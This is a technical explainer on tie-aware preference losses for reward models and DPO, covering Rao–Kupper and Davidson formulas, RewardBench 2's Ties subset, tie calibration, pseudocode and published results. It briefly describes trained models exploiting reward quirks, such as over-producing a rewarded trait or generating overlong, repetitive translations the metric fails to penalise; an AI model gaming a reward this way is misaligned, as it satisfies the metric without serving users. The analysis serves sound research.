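For a win, d is the winner's score minus the loser's. For a tie, d can be taken in either order because the loss is the same. The tie loss is the sum of two win losses, one in each direction, minus a term that depends only on ν and so has no effect on training when ν is fixed. A developer can therefore get the same updates from ordinary Bradley–Terry code by entering each tied pair twice, once with each answer as the winner, and subtracting α from every d.

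### One batch by hand

Suppose ν = 3, so α is 1.10, and a batch contains two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the judge preferred the answer the reward model scores at 1.5 over the one it scores at 0.5. In the second, the judge declared a tie, but the model scores the answers at 2.0 and 0.0.

| | Decisive pair | Tied pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gap d | 1 | 2 |
| Predicted win / tie / loss | 47.5% / 41.5% / 10.9% | 71.1% / 24.6% / 4.3% |
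| Loss | −log 0.475 = 0.74 | −log 0.246 = 1.40 |
| Slope | −0.52 | 0.67 |
| Gap after one step | 1.52 | 1.33 |
| Loss after one step | 0.50 | 1.02 |

The slope for a win is minus the total probability of the other two outcomes, here −(0.415 + 0.109). The slope for a tie is the first answer's chance of winning minus the second's, so it is zero when the scores are equal. The step in the table subtracts each slope from its gap, as if the gaps could change independently. In a real network, all pairs share the same weights, so correcting one gap also changes others.

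Under Bradley–Terry with half-wins, the same two pairs would have slopes of −0.27 and 0.38. The tie-aware loss is steeper for both pairs because a win is stronger evidence of a real difference when the judge could have declared a tie, and a tie at a gap of 2 is more surprising.

A Davidson loss penalises ties at wide score gaps less. Its slope is an answer's expected points minus the points it received, with a tie worth half a point. With ν = 1, equal answers again tie half the time, and at a gap of 2 the predicted rates are 53.4% wins and 39.3% ties for the higher-scoring answer. Its expected points are therefore 0.534 + 0.393/2, or 0.73, so a tie gives a slope of only 0.73 − 0.5, or 0.23.

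### Setting the tie parameter

A developer can fix the tie parameter in advance, but a wrong value distorts the scores the reward model learns. Suppose the judges follow the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 1.5, so that equally good answers tie 20% of the time, and the developer trains with ν = 3. With unlimited data, the reward model learns a score gap of 1.46 where the true gap is 1, because at ν = 3 only a larger gap can account for so few ties. If the judges instead follow ν = 3 and the developer trains with ν = 1.5, the reward model learns a gap of 0.66.

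Alternatively, the developer can train α along with the network. In the batch above, the win pushes α down with a slope of 0.52 and the tie pushes it up with a slope of 1.00, so α rises. α must stay above zero because ties become impossible at zero. To ensure this, the developer can train an unrestricted number a and set α = log(1 + e^a).

Learning α requires recorded ties. Without them, every win pushes α towards zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. If the data combines several datasets with different rules for declaring a tie, learning a separate α for each is safer than sharing one.

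Rescaling the scores after training also breaks the tie predictions, because the threshold is in log-odds. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, and the predicted chance of a tie falls from 41.5% to 24.6%. Doubling the threshold as well gives 53.4%, not the original 41.5%, because the formula also assumes a fixed amount of random error in the judge's perception. The developer has to keep the scaling factor and divide the gap by it before using the formula. The same goes for whitened rewards.

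### Margins and graded verdicts

The Rao–Kupper loss for a win has the same form as the margin loss that Meta used for Llama 2 in 2023, −log σ(d − m). Rao–Kupper subtracts a constant α from the winner's reward gap d, whereas Meta's margin m varied with the annotator's rating.

Suppose the margin m is 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". When the two scores are equal, the slope of the margin loss is −0.95 for the first rating and −0.50 for the second. The loss pushes the scores apart less strongly for a near-tie, but it still pushes them apart, and it never narrows a gap that is already too wide.

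Some developers use "margin" to mean a weight that multiplies the loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward From Preferences* (2026) includes a baseline that uses weights of 10, 3 or 1, depending on how far apart the two answers' quality labels are. Training still pushes apart the scores of two answers labelled "good", but with a tenth of the weight used for a good answer and a bad one.

Liu and colleagues use a margin to correct datasets in which labellers had to pick a winner. They subtract the amount by which random tie-breaking would shrink the gap between the two responses' rewards. The correction can restore the scale of the rewards, but it can't identify which pairs were ties.

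A graded scale that includes "about the same" suits an ordinal model, which extends Rao–Kupper with more thresholds. Suppose the judge says "slightly better" when the perceived difference is between 0.5 and 2, and "much better" above that. At a true gap of 1, the model predicts these verdicts on the first answer:

| Much better | Slightly better | About the same | Slightly worse | Much worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
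| 26.9% | 35.4% | 19.5% | 13.5% | 4.7% |

The loss is again the negative logarithm of the recorded verdict's probability. "About the same" pulls the gap towards zero. "Slightly better" pulls it towards a moderate value, raising it when it is too small and lowering it when it is too large, whereas an ordinary win can only raise it.

When annotators rate each answer separately, a developer can also train the model to predict the ratings. Two answers rated 4 then have the same target, so there is no need for a tie parameter. This method depends on annotators using the rating scale consistently.

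### A distribution over scores

The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward From Preferences* gives each answer a probability distribution over whole-number scores from 1 to 9. The model is a language model with a grading prompt, and the distribution comes from the probabilities it assigns to the nine digits as the next token, rescaled to add up to one. The probability that one answer beats another is the probability that a score drawn from the first answer's distribution is higher than a score drawn from the second's.

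The scores drawn for two answers can be equal, so the model gives a probability for a tie. If both answers have a 50% chance of a 7 and a 50% chance of an 8, the scores match half the time and each answer wins a quarter of the time. But the training objective counts only the cases in which the chosen answer scores higher, so it treats a tie the same as a lower score for the chosen answer.

In this example the loss is −log 0.25, or 1.39. If the model were certain that both answers deserved an 8, the chosen answer would have no chance of scoring higher and the loss would be infinite. Training therefore pushes the chosen answer's score towards 9 and the rejected one's towards 1, even if the answers are equally good. A developer with tie labels could add a tie as a third outcome, using the probability that both answers draw the same score, but the paper's model trains only on pairs with a winner.

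A variant called Region Flooding Tuning comes closer to recognising equal answers. It labels each answer good, normal or bad and assigns a third of the scale to each label. If both answers are good, training steers both scores into the range from 7 to 9, where they can differ by at most 2. Within that range, it still favours a higher score for the chosen answer.

On four benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2 without the quality labels and 73.9 with them, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o, the best earlier model in the comparison. Replacing the new loss with Bradley–Terry on the same network lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. The labels did improve calibration, cutting the average mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%. All four benchmarks test whether a model picks the better or best answer, so these results don't measure how it scores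 equally good answers.

The results also depend on how the developer turns the nine score probabilities into one reward. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another has a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8. Both get a reward of 7 if the developer uses the most likely score, but they get 7.4 and 7.1 if the developer uses the average. Using the most likely score cut performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced too many ties, which can only lose points on benchmarks where every question has a winner.

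### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

*RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward models, consists of prompts that each have one chosen and one rejected answer. According to its leaderboard's notes on Hugging Face, a reward model gets a comparison right if it scores the chosen answer higher. The benchmark has no tied pairs, so two reward models can both get every comparison right even if one scores equally good answers 0.1 apart and the other scores them 4 apart.

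### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, added a test for this. The Ties subset has 102 prompts, written by hand with help from AI models, each with several correct and several incorrect answers. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. The score for the subset is a weighted combination of two checks:

- **Accuracy:** every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one.
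- **Margin:** the gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

The scores below are invented to show how the checks work.

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Green | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Violet | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Pink (wrong) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Brown (wrong) | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Highest minus lowest correct score | 0.9 | 4.0 |
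| Lowest correct minus highest wrong score | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Both models pass the accuracy check, but only Model A passes the margin check. A language model trained on Model B's rewards would gain 4.0 by switching from violet to red and only 0.5 by switching from pink to violet. Malik and colleagues want the incentive for being correct to outweigh the incentive for always giving the same correct answer.

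Because the margin check compares two gaps from the same model, doubling every score doesn't change the result, so reward models with different scales can be compared. However, the check doesn't set an absolute limit on how far apart the correct answers can score. A model whose scores for correct answers differ by 3 still passes if the wrong answers score 3.5 lower, which is easy to achieve when they are as obviously wrong as "brown".

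These are some of the results in the 2025 paper:

| Reward model or judge | Overall | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The last two rows include the highest Ties score among the authors' own models and the lowest among the top models the paper lists. The overall score weights six categories equally, so the 102 Ties prompts determine a sixth of it, though the benchmark has 1,865 prompts. Without Ties, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would average 77.0 and the Llama model 73.6, reversing their order.

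This matters when comparing papers, because not all of them include the subset. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves it out as unsuited to its evaluation method, whereas *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists it among the categories.

A reward model can do well on Ties without a tie-aware loss. Malik and colleagues trained reward models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, using two preference datasets. Their best models based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 on Ties after training on one dataset, 56.0 after training on the other, and 87.6 after training on both. With both datasets, the best model based on Llama 3.1 scored 76.4 at 8 billion parameters and 88.3 at 70 billion. However, short factual answers such as colours may be unusually easy to recognise as equal, so a high score on Ties is weak evidence that a model can recognise a tie between two essays with different strengths.

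### Tie calibration

Another test is whether the reward model gives similar scores to the two responses in pairs that people call ties. This requires a cut-off for how small a gap counts as a tie, and machine translation researchers have a method for choosing one. Some of their automatic metrics are regression models, which resemble reward models and almost never give two translations exactly the same score. Others have only a small set of possible scores, so they often produce ties.

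In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) count a metric as correct on a pair if it ranks the pair as people did, or predicts a tie where people's scores were equal. Their tie calibration procedure tries the score differences in the data as cut-offs, treats every smaller difference as a predicted tie, and keeps the cut-off with the highest accuracy.

Here is the calculation for six invented pairs of answers and four possible cut-offs:

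| Score gap | Human verdict | Cut-off 0 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 1 | Cut-off 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Tie | wrong | right | right | right |
| −0.2 | First better | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| −0.3 | Tie | wrong | right | right | right |
| 0.7 | Tie | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 1.2 | First better | right | right | right | wrong |
| −2.0 | Second better | right | right | right | right |
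| **Correct** | | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

With any cut-off between 0.7 and 1.2, the model gets five pairs right. At a cut-off of 1, it predicts four ties, three of which are real, so its precision on ties is 75%. It finds all three real ties, so its recall is 100%. Deutsch and colleagues recommend looking at both figures, because overall accuracy may not show whether a model is good at ties and poor at ranking, or the reverse.

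The main English–German test had about 120,000 pairs of translations, and human scores tied in 53% of them, mostly because neither translation contained an error. A metric that never predicted a tie could therefore get at most 47% right. After calibration, the best metric reached 60.5%, while a dummy metric that predicted a tie for every pair scored 53.4%. A reward model's calibrated accuracy is hard to interpret without this baseline.

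The best cut-off was 0.04 for one metric and 15 for another, because their scales differ. A cut-off may also not carry over to new data. For the metric BLEURT, the cut-off chosen on one year's Chinese–English data worked poorly on the next year's. Deutsch and colleagues suspect this was because the tie rate rose from 23% to 41%. They defend choosing the cut-off on the test data as a fair way to compare metrics. A developer who wants to label ties in new data needs to choose the cut-off using separate pairs with a similar tie rate.

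Accuracy also fails to reward predicting ties when they are uncommon, because predicting a tie improves accuracy only if a tie is the most likely of the three verdicts. If equal answers tie 20% of the time, each answer wins 40% of the time, so the best cut-off is zero even for a reward model that estimates every gap exactly. A positive cut-off helps only if ties make up more than a third of verdicts on equal answers. Even with ν = 3, where equal answers tie half the time, the best cut-off is 0.85, below the judge's threshold of 1.10.

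A developer can test a tie-aware reward model without a cut-off by checking its predicted probabilities against held-out pairs. Among pairs with a predicted 20% chance of a tie, about 20% should be ties.

### What a spurious gap does in training

A small reward gap between equally good answers can have a large effect once a language model trains on the rewards, because the ideal model under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by e^(gap/β). Suppose the reference model names each colour of the rainbow equally often, about 14% of the time, and the reward model scores red 0.2 higher than the other six. Under Bradley–Terry, a judge would prefer red to any one of the others only 55% of the time. With β = 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, the ideal model names red 90% of the time.

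The effect is wider if the gap depends on a trait that appears across many prompts. Suppose the reward model adds 0.3 for a line stating the answer's confidence, like the one in the answer about Ninette de Valois, and the reference model includes such a line in 5% of its answers. With β = 0.1, the ideal model includes it in 51% of its answers, although the answers are no better.

Best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, however small its lead. If a quarter of equally good answers have a trait that earns a tiny bonus, and nothing else separates their scores, the best of 16 has that trait 99% of the time. Shrinking the bonus doesn't help unless it reaches exactly zero. A developer can instead choose at random among the answers that score within a calibrated cut-off of the top score.

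A reward model that handles ties badly can damage a language model without lowering its scores on ordinary benchmarks. Malik and colleagues trained language models with several of their reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. The language model trained with a reward model that scored 31.1 on Ties averaged 60.2, while the one trained with a reward model that scored 62.8 averaged 59.8. The tasks didn't measure how varied the answers were, so a model that always named red when asked for a colour could have done as well on them.

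## Writing a DPO loss that includes ties

The tie-aware losses for reward models depend only on the gap between two rewards. DPO gives each answer an implicit reward, so a developer can put the gap between two answers' implicit rewards into the same formulas and train the language model directly.

### From a flag to a loss

Each training record holds a prompt, two answers A and B, and a flag. A flag of 0 means that A won, and a flag of 1 means that the answers tied, in which case their order has no meaning. The reward gap is the same as in ordinary DPO:

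d = β log[π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B) / π_ref(B)]

As with reward models, the loss on a pair is minus the logarithm of the recorded verdict's probability, and the full objective adds these up:

loss = −Σ log P(A wins) − Σ log P(tie)

The first sum covers the decisive pairs and the second covers the tied pairs. Chen and colleagues wrote two versions, DPO-RK with the Rao–Kupper model and DPO-D with the Davidson model:

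DPO-RK, win: −log σ(d − α)

DPO-RK, tie: −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(ν² − 1)

DPO-D, win: log(1 + e^(−d) + 2νe^(−d/2))

DPO-D, tie: log(1 + e^(−d) + 2νe^(−d/2)) + d/2 − log 2ν

The terms of the DPO-RK loss match those of the Rao–Kupper loss for reward models, so α is log ν and the tie term is again the sum of two shifted win losses and a constant.

The Davidson tie term is easier to read in another form:

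log(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν) − log 2ν

As ν approaches 0, the 2ν inside the first logarithm vanishes, leaving log(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2)), which is the half-win loss. The constant −log 2ν grows without limit, but it doesn't depend on d. DPO-D's win term also becomes the ordinary DPO loss, so ordinary DPO with half-wins is a limiting case of DPO-D. Moya and colleagues analyse this case when they average a tie's DPO loss over both orders of the answers. For DPO-RK, as ν approaches 1, the tie term becomes two ordinary DPO losses, one in each direction, which add up to twice the half-win loss.

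If the verdicts follow Davidson's model, the formula for the ideal DPO model also applies to DPO-D, with P(A wins) / P(B wins) in place of γ/(1 − γ). If A wins 38.7% of the time and loses 14.3%, and β = 0.5, the ideal model's probability ratio between A and B is about 7.4 times the reference model's.

### One formula under several names

Guo and colleagues published TODO, or Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization, at ICLR 2025. Its tie probability looks different from DPO-RK's:

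P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) / [(1 + e^(d+α)) (1 + e^(−d+α))]

But e^(2α) is ν², and the two factors in the denominator are 1/σ(−d − α) and 1/σ(d − α), so the formulas are identical. The win terms are identical too, so the losses differ only in the threshold α, which is 0.5 in TODO and about 1.10 in DPO-RK. Liu and colleagues use the same loss under the name TDPO, with a threshold of 1.61.

If the data has no ties, the loss reduces to −log σ(d − α), which Chen and colleagues note is DPO with a fixed offset. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed DPO with an offset (ODPO) in 2024 to require a wider gap when one answer is much better than the other.

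Guo and colleagues suggest extending ODPO to ties by putting each pair's offset in place of α in the tie formula. This fails if the offset is the difference between the answers' quality scores. Two answers with equal scores have an offset of 0, which makes the probability of a tie 0 and the loss infinite. Tied pairs therefore need their own positive threshold.

Liu and colleagues propose correcting for randomly broken ties with a bias term that is negative when d is positive. A developer who applies this correction as an offset has to add the term to d, which gives a loss of −log σ(0.77) at d = 1 and ν = 3. Subtracting it would shrink the learned gap a second time.

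### The pull on a tied pair

Training on a pair raises its gap d if the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to d is positive, and lowers it if the derivative is negative. These signs are the opposite of those for the loss slopes in earlier sections.

| Loss | Tied pair, d = 1 | Tied pair, d = 3 | Decisive pair, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, leading answer labelled winner | +0.27 | +0.05 | +0.27 |
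| DPO with half-wins | −0.23 | −0.45 | +0.27 |
| DPO-RK, ν = 3 | −0.37 | −0.85 | +0.52 |
| TODO, α = 0.5 | −0.44 | −0.89 | +0.38 |
| DPO-D, ν = 1 | −0.12 | −0.32 | +0.38 |

At d = 1, the model already favours the first answer. Ordinary DPO with that answer as the nominal winner widens the gap, while the other four losses narrow it. If the model favours the second answer instead, the signs for those four losses flip, so they still narrow the gap.

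As the gap between the model's scores for two tied answers widens, the size of the loss gradient with respect to that gap approaches 1 under Rao–Kupper and ½ under Davidson or half-wins. DPO-RK therefore updates the model more strongly than the other two when it scores tied answers far apart. This corrects the model's large mistakes faster but gives more influence to ties that the judge got wrong.

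The gradient with respect to the log-probabilities is the derivative multiplied by β. This matters when coding gradients by hand, because the formulas published by Guo and colleagues include β for decisive pairs but omit it for ties. With their β of 0.01, copying both formulas would make the gradient for every tie 100 times too large. Automatic differentiation of the loss avoids the problem.

### Setting the tie parameter

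The most direct method starts from t, the share of ties between evenly matched answers:

Rao–Kupper: ν = (1 + t) / (1 − t)

Davidson: ν = t / (1 − t)

If evenly matched answers tie 20% of the time, ν is 1.5 for Rao–Kupper, which makes α about 0.41, and 0.25 for Davidson.

The tie rate of a whole dataset is usually too low for this calculation because the dataset includes unequal pairs. Suppose the true ν is 3, and half the pairs have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 3. About 31% of all verdicts are then ties, and putting that figure into the formula gives ν = 1.9. To estimate t, a developer can collect several verdicts on each pair in a sample and use the pairs whose wins and losses split evenly.

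A tie rate that the developer created is no guide to choosing ν. Chen and colleagues designed their translation data so that half of the training pairs are ties. They always labeled the closest translations as ties, whereas ν = 3 assumes that equally good answers tie only half the time.

Guo and colleagues chose α by simulating the losses at the start of training, allowing at most 1.0 on decisive pairs and 1.5 on ties. Every gap in DPO starts at 0, where these limits restrict α to between about 0.45 and 0.54. But the size of the tie loss is a poor guide to its effect, since it includes the constant log(ν² − 1), which doesn't affect the gradient. The gradient on ties is larger when α is smaller, contrary to Guo and colleagues' argument that a threshold near zero would give ties too little weight. At a gap of 1, its size is 0.46 when α is close to 0, 0.44 at 0.5 and 0.37 at 1.10.

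Tuning is the alternative, and a developer should include β in the search. Testing five values of β with four of α takes 20 training runs. Guo and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.2. On UltraFeedback, training diverged at 0.8 and 1.2 without ties, but not when 20% of the pairs were ties. They blame vanishing gradients, although a higher threshold increases the gradient on decisive pairs. More likely, training diverged because, without ties, nothing counteracted this larger gradient. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on Chatbot Arena data diverged at 1.2 even with 17% ties.

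The paper also leaves some doubt about which threshold produced its results. It gives the setting as α = 0.5, but the TODO scores in its comparison with other methods exactly match the appendix's scores for α = 0.1. At that value, equal answers tie only 5% of the time.

The threshold also determines whether the trained model can label ties. A tie can be the most likely verdict only if ν is above 2 in DPO-RK or above 0.5 in DPO-D. TODO's threshold of 0.5 corresponds to ν = 1.65 in DPO-RK, which is below the required 2.

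### Learning the threshold

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on graded verdicts and learn the thresholds between grades at the same time. They also describe a DPO version of this method but do not test it. It has one threshold for each step on the grading scale. When the only grades are win, tie and loss, and the thresholds are symmetric, it is DPO-RK with a learned α.

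When the threshold α is learned, training can lower the loss by scaling up the gaps and the threshold together, without making the model any better at distinguishing the pairs. If α = 1 and a model gives a decisive pair a gap of 2 and a tied pair a gap of 0, the losses are 0.31 and 0.77. Doubling the gaps and the threshold lowers them to 0.13 and 0.27. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once a model has put every training pair on the correct side of the thresholds, scaling everything up always lowers the loss, so no finite solution minimizes it. In DPO, doubling a gap squares the factor by which the ratio of the two answers' probabilities differs from the reference model's ratio, which moves the model further from the reference.

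They add a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. The penalty stops the runaway scaling but also pulls α below the value that best fits the judges' verdicts, so a developer should compare the predicted tie rates with held-out verdicts. A fixed threshold also prevents the scaling, because widening the gaps then no longer makes ties more probable.

### How β changes the effect of a tie

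The threshold α describes the judges' tendency to declare ties, in log-odds, while β determines how far the language model's probabilities must move to express a given gap. If α comes from the judges' tie rate, it should stay the same when β changes.

β does change how closely a tie holds the model to the reference. Suppose training has changed the ratio between two tied answers' probabilities by a factor of 22,000, or e^10. With β = 0.1, this is a gap of 1, and DPO-RK pulls it back with a force of 0.37. With β = 0.01, the gap is only 0.1 and the force is 0.04. Multiplying by β to get the gradient on the log-probabilities then widens the difference to a factor of about 100.

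The threshold also becomes harder to reach as β falls. At d = α, the Rao–Kupper model gives the leading answer a 50% chance of winning outright. The table shows how much the ratio between the answers' probabilities must change for d to reach α.

| Method | α | β | Change in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-RK | 1.10 | 1 | 3 times |
| DPO-RK | 1.10 | 0.1 | 59,000 times |
| TDPO | 1.61 | 0.1 | 9.8 million times |
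| TODO | 0.5 | 0.01 | 5 × 10²¹ times |

TODO has the smallest threshold of the three but requires by far the largest change, because its β is so low. Over a 200-token answer, that change is about 28% per token if it all falls on one of the two answers. Comparing thresholds across papers without accounting for β is therefore misleading.

### Pseudocode

Chen and colleagues have published their code. The core of either loss takes only a few lines:

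```
for each pair (prompt, A, B, tie):    # A is the winner if tie = 0
    ratio_A = logp(A) - logp_ref(A)
    ratio_B = logp(B) - logp_ref(B)
    d = beta * (ratio_A - ratio_B)

    if using Rao-Kupper:
        win_loss = -logsigmoid(d - alpha)
        tie_loss = win_loss - logsigmoid(-d - alpha)
                   - log(exp(2 * alpha) - 1)

    if using Davidson:
        total = logsumexp(d/2, -d/2, log(2 * nu))
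        win_loss = total - d/2
        tie_loss = total - log(2 * nu)

    loss = tie_loss if tie else win_loss

batch_loss = mean of loss over all pairs
```

Two quick tests catch most coding errors. Before the first update, every d is 0, so with ν = 3 in DPO-RK or ν = 1 in DPO-D, the loss should be 1.386 on each decisive pair and 0.693 on each tied pair. Swapping the answers in a tied pair should not change its loss.

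Using logsigmoid and logsumexp prevents rounding errors. Code that calculates the probability of a tie as 1 minus the sum of the two win probabilities returns zero in single precision once the gap reaches about 20, which makes the loss infinite.

The last line averages the loss over all pairs. If the code instead averages the decisive and tied pairs separately and then adds the results, each tie in a batch of 80 decisive and 20 tied pairs gets four times the weight of a decisive pair.

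### Faults in the data

Ties that the judge got wrong cancel real preferences. Consider a group of similar pairs in which one answer is always better. With correct labels, the loss pushes the gap up without limit. If the judge calls some of the pairs ties, the gap settles where the two forces balance:

| Wins mislabelled as ties | DPO with half-wins | DPO-RK, ν = 3 | DPO-D, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
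| 20% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

DPO-D tolerates false ties best because its pull on them is weakest. False ties do the most damage when the judge repeatedly misses the same kind of difference. If it overlooks wrong dates, for example, the tied pairs train the model to treat a wrong date as harmless. Liu and colleagues suspect that TDPO did worse with Qwen's labels than with Llama's because Qwen labeled too many pairs as ties.

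The rule for flagging ties is worth checking on a sample of pairs. Chen and colleagues used two new rules in their later experiments. In translation, they counted two answers as tied if different metrics ranked them differently. The metrics may disagree because the answers have different strengths or because one of the metrics is wrong. In mathematics, they sampled eight solutions to each problem and, if all eight were correct, took a random pair as a tie. This works well if only the final answer matters, but one of the solutions could contain faulty reasoning.

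Filtering out the ties but keeping the tie-aware loss causes a different problem. Suppose one kind of answer wins 73.1% of the decisive verdicts. Ordinary DPO fits a gap of 1. With no ties in the data, TODO fits a gap of 1.28, DPO-RK 1.73 and DPO-D 2, because under each of these losses an absence of ties implies a wide gap. Guo and colleagues deliberately apply TODO to data without ties, where it works as DPO with an offset. In that case, α is better treated as an ordinary tuning setting, since it no longer describes how often the judges declare ties.

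A gap near zero on tied pairs doesn't prove that the ties are helping. Likelihood displacement may not show up in d, so it helps to log the two answers' probabilities separately. A tie can also affect other pairs. Moya and colleagues show that when a tie shifts some of the model's weights, the decisive pairs counteract the shift and the other weights readjust. As a result, a tie that narrows its own gap can still increase the model's overall reliance on irrelevant features.

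## Results of training with tie-aware losses

Three groups have compared language models trained with tie-aware losses to models trained with ordinary DPO. Chen and colleagues tested DPO-RK and DPO-D on translation, summarization and mathematics. Guo and colleagues tested TODO on chat data, and Liu and colleagues ran a simulation and several small experiments in 2024. All three groups report gains, but these could come from the ties, from the margin the loss imposes on decisive pairs, or from keeping the model closer to the reference model. Most of the experiments changed more than one of these at a time.

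The groups also counted different things as ties:

| Experiment | What counted as a tie | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-RK and DPO-D, translation, 2024 | The two translations with the closest scores | BLEURT |
| DPO-RK and DPO-D, summarization, 2024 | The pair with the smallest implicit reward gap for each post | A DPO-trained model |
| DPO-RK and DPO-D, translation, 2025 | Two translations that different metrics ranked differently | Several metrics |
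| DPO-RK and DPO-D, mathematics, 2025 | A random pair of solutions when all eight were correct | The answer key |
| TODO, UltraFeedback | Equal quality scores | GPT-4 |
| TODO, Chatbot Arena | A vote for a tie | Website visitors |
| TDPO, HH-RLHF | Answers labelled "equally good" | Llama or Qwen |

Only one of these experiments used ties that people declared. A tie between two correct solutions to an arithmetic problem also has little in common with a tie between two translations on which metrics disagree, so a result for one kind of tie may not hold for another.

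### Matching DPO while staying closer to the reference

In their 2024 experiments, Chen and colleagues trained models with two tie-aware losses, DPO-RK (ν = 3) and DPO-D (ν = 1), on the same decisive and tied pairs that had lowered scores under ordinary DPO. These models scored about as high as models trained with ordinary DPO on decisive pairs alone. The translation rows below show each method's best BLEURT score, from the run that reached it with the lowest KL divergence, excluding the DPO run with overlong translations. The summarization rows show runs with a KL divergence near 10.

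| Task | Method | β | Score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | DPO without ties | 1.55 | 67.1 | 29.0 |
| Chinese–English | DPO-RK with ties | 0.5 | 67.1 | 11.7 |
| Chinese–English | DPO-D with ties | 0.8 | 67.1 | 13.3 |
| French–English | DPO without ties | 1.5 | 76.5 | 10.7 |
| French–English | DPO-RK with ties | 0.5 | 76.6 | 13.3 |
| French–English | DPO-D with ties | 1.0 | 76.6 | 10.3 |
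| Summarization | DPO without ties | 0.3 | 63.7% | 10.0 |
| Summarization | DPO-RK with ties | 0.3 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| Summarization | DPO-D with ties | 0.5 | 67.2% | 9.9 |

On Chinese–English, the tie-aware losses reached the same score as ordinary DPO at less than half the KL divergence. But ordinary DPO still had its best score at β = 1.55, the highest value in the sweep. A higher β might have reduced its KL divergence to 12 without lowering the score, so this comparison doesn't establish an advantage for the tie-aware losses.

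DPO-D and DPO-RK had no such advantage on French–English. Ordinary DPO had a KL divergence of 10.7, about the same as DPO-D and lower than DPO-RK. It also scored 86.5 on the second metric, COMET, compared with 86.3 for DPO-D and 85.7 for DPO-RK in the runs above.

Some of the tie-aware French–English runs produced translations that were much too long. At β = 0.5, the DPO-D model's translations were more than four times as long as the human ones. They still scored 76.1 on BLEURT, but their COMET score was 75.1, ten points below the untrained model's. DPO-RK's translations grew longer as β rose, reaching 57% longer than the human ones at β = 1.2. A higher β normally prevents this kind of failure, in which a model produces long, repetitive text that the metric does not penalize.

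Summarization provides the best evidence for the tie-aware losses, because the runs cover similar ranges of KL divergence. At a divergence of about 6, DPO-RK's win rate was 65.6% and ordinary DPO's was 59.0%. At about 4, the figures were 61.7% and 57.8%. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so no single comparison is conclusive, but DPO-RK was consistently ahead at low divergence. The advantage disappears at high divergence. DPO-D and ordinary DPO both peaked at 71.5%, at divergences of 54 and 57 respectively, while DPO-RK never exceeded 68.0%.

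### Recognising ties in new data

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could tell ties from wins. They built a test set of 3,980 decisive and 3,980 tied Chinese–English pairs, using the same BLEURT rule as for the training data. Each model supplied the reward gaps, and the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula turned each gap into a label. Calling every pair decisive would score 50%. These are the results for models trained with β = 0.1:

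| Training | Formula | Overall accuracy | On decisive pairs | On tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without ties | Rao–Kupper | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO with ties | Rao–Kupper | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO-RK with ties | Rao–Kupper | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| DPO without ties | Davidson | 65.3% | 84.4% | 46.3% |
| DPO with ties | Davidson | 71.0% | 59.1% | 82.8% |
| DPO-D with ties | Davidson | 73.8% | 79.6% | 67.9% |

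Part of this difference may come from the scale of the gaps. With these tie parameters, a tie is the most likely outcome only if the gap is below 0.85 under Rao–Kupper or 1.39 under Davidson. Those cut-offs suit models trained with the matching loss. Ordinary DPO without ties produces much larger gaps, so using tie calibration to choose a higher cut-off might have raised DPO's accuracy.

Dividing the average gap on decisive pairs by the standard deviation of the gaps on tied pairs gives a comparison that doesn't depend on scale. A high ratio means the model separates decisive pairs much more than tied ones.

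| Training (β = 0.1) | Average gap, decisive pairs | Standard deviation, tied pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without ties | 8.2 | 13.2 | 0.6 |
| DPO with ties | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| DPO-RK with ties | 2.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| DPO-D with ties | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

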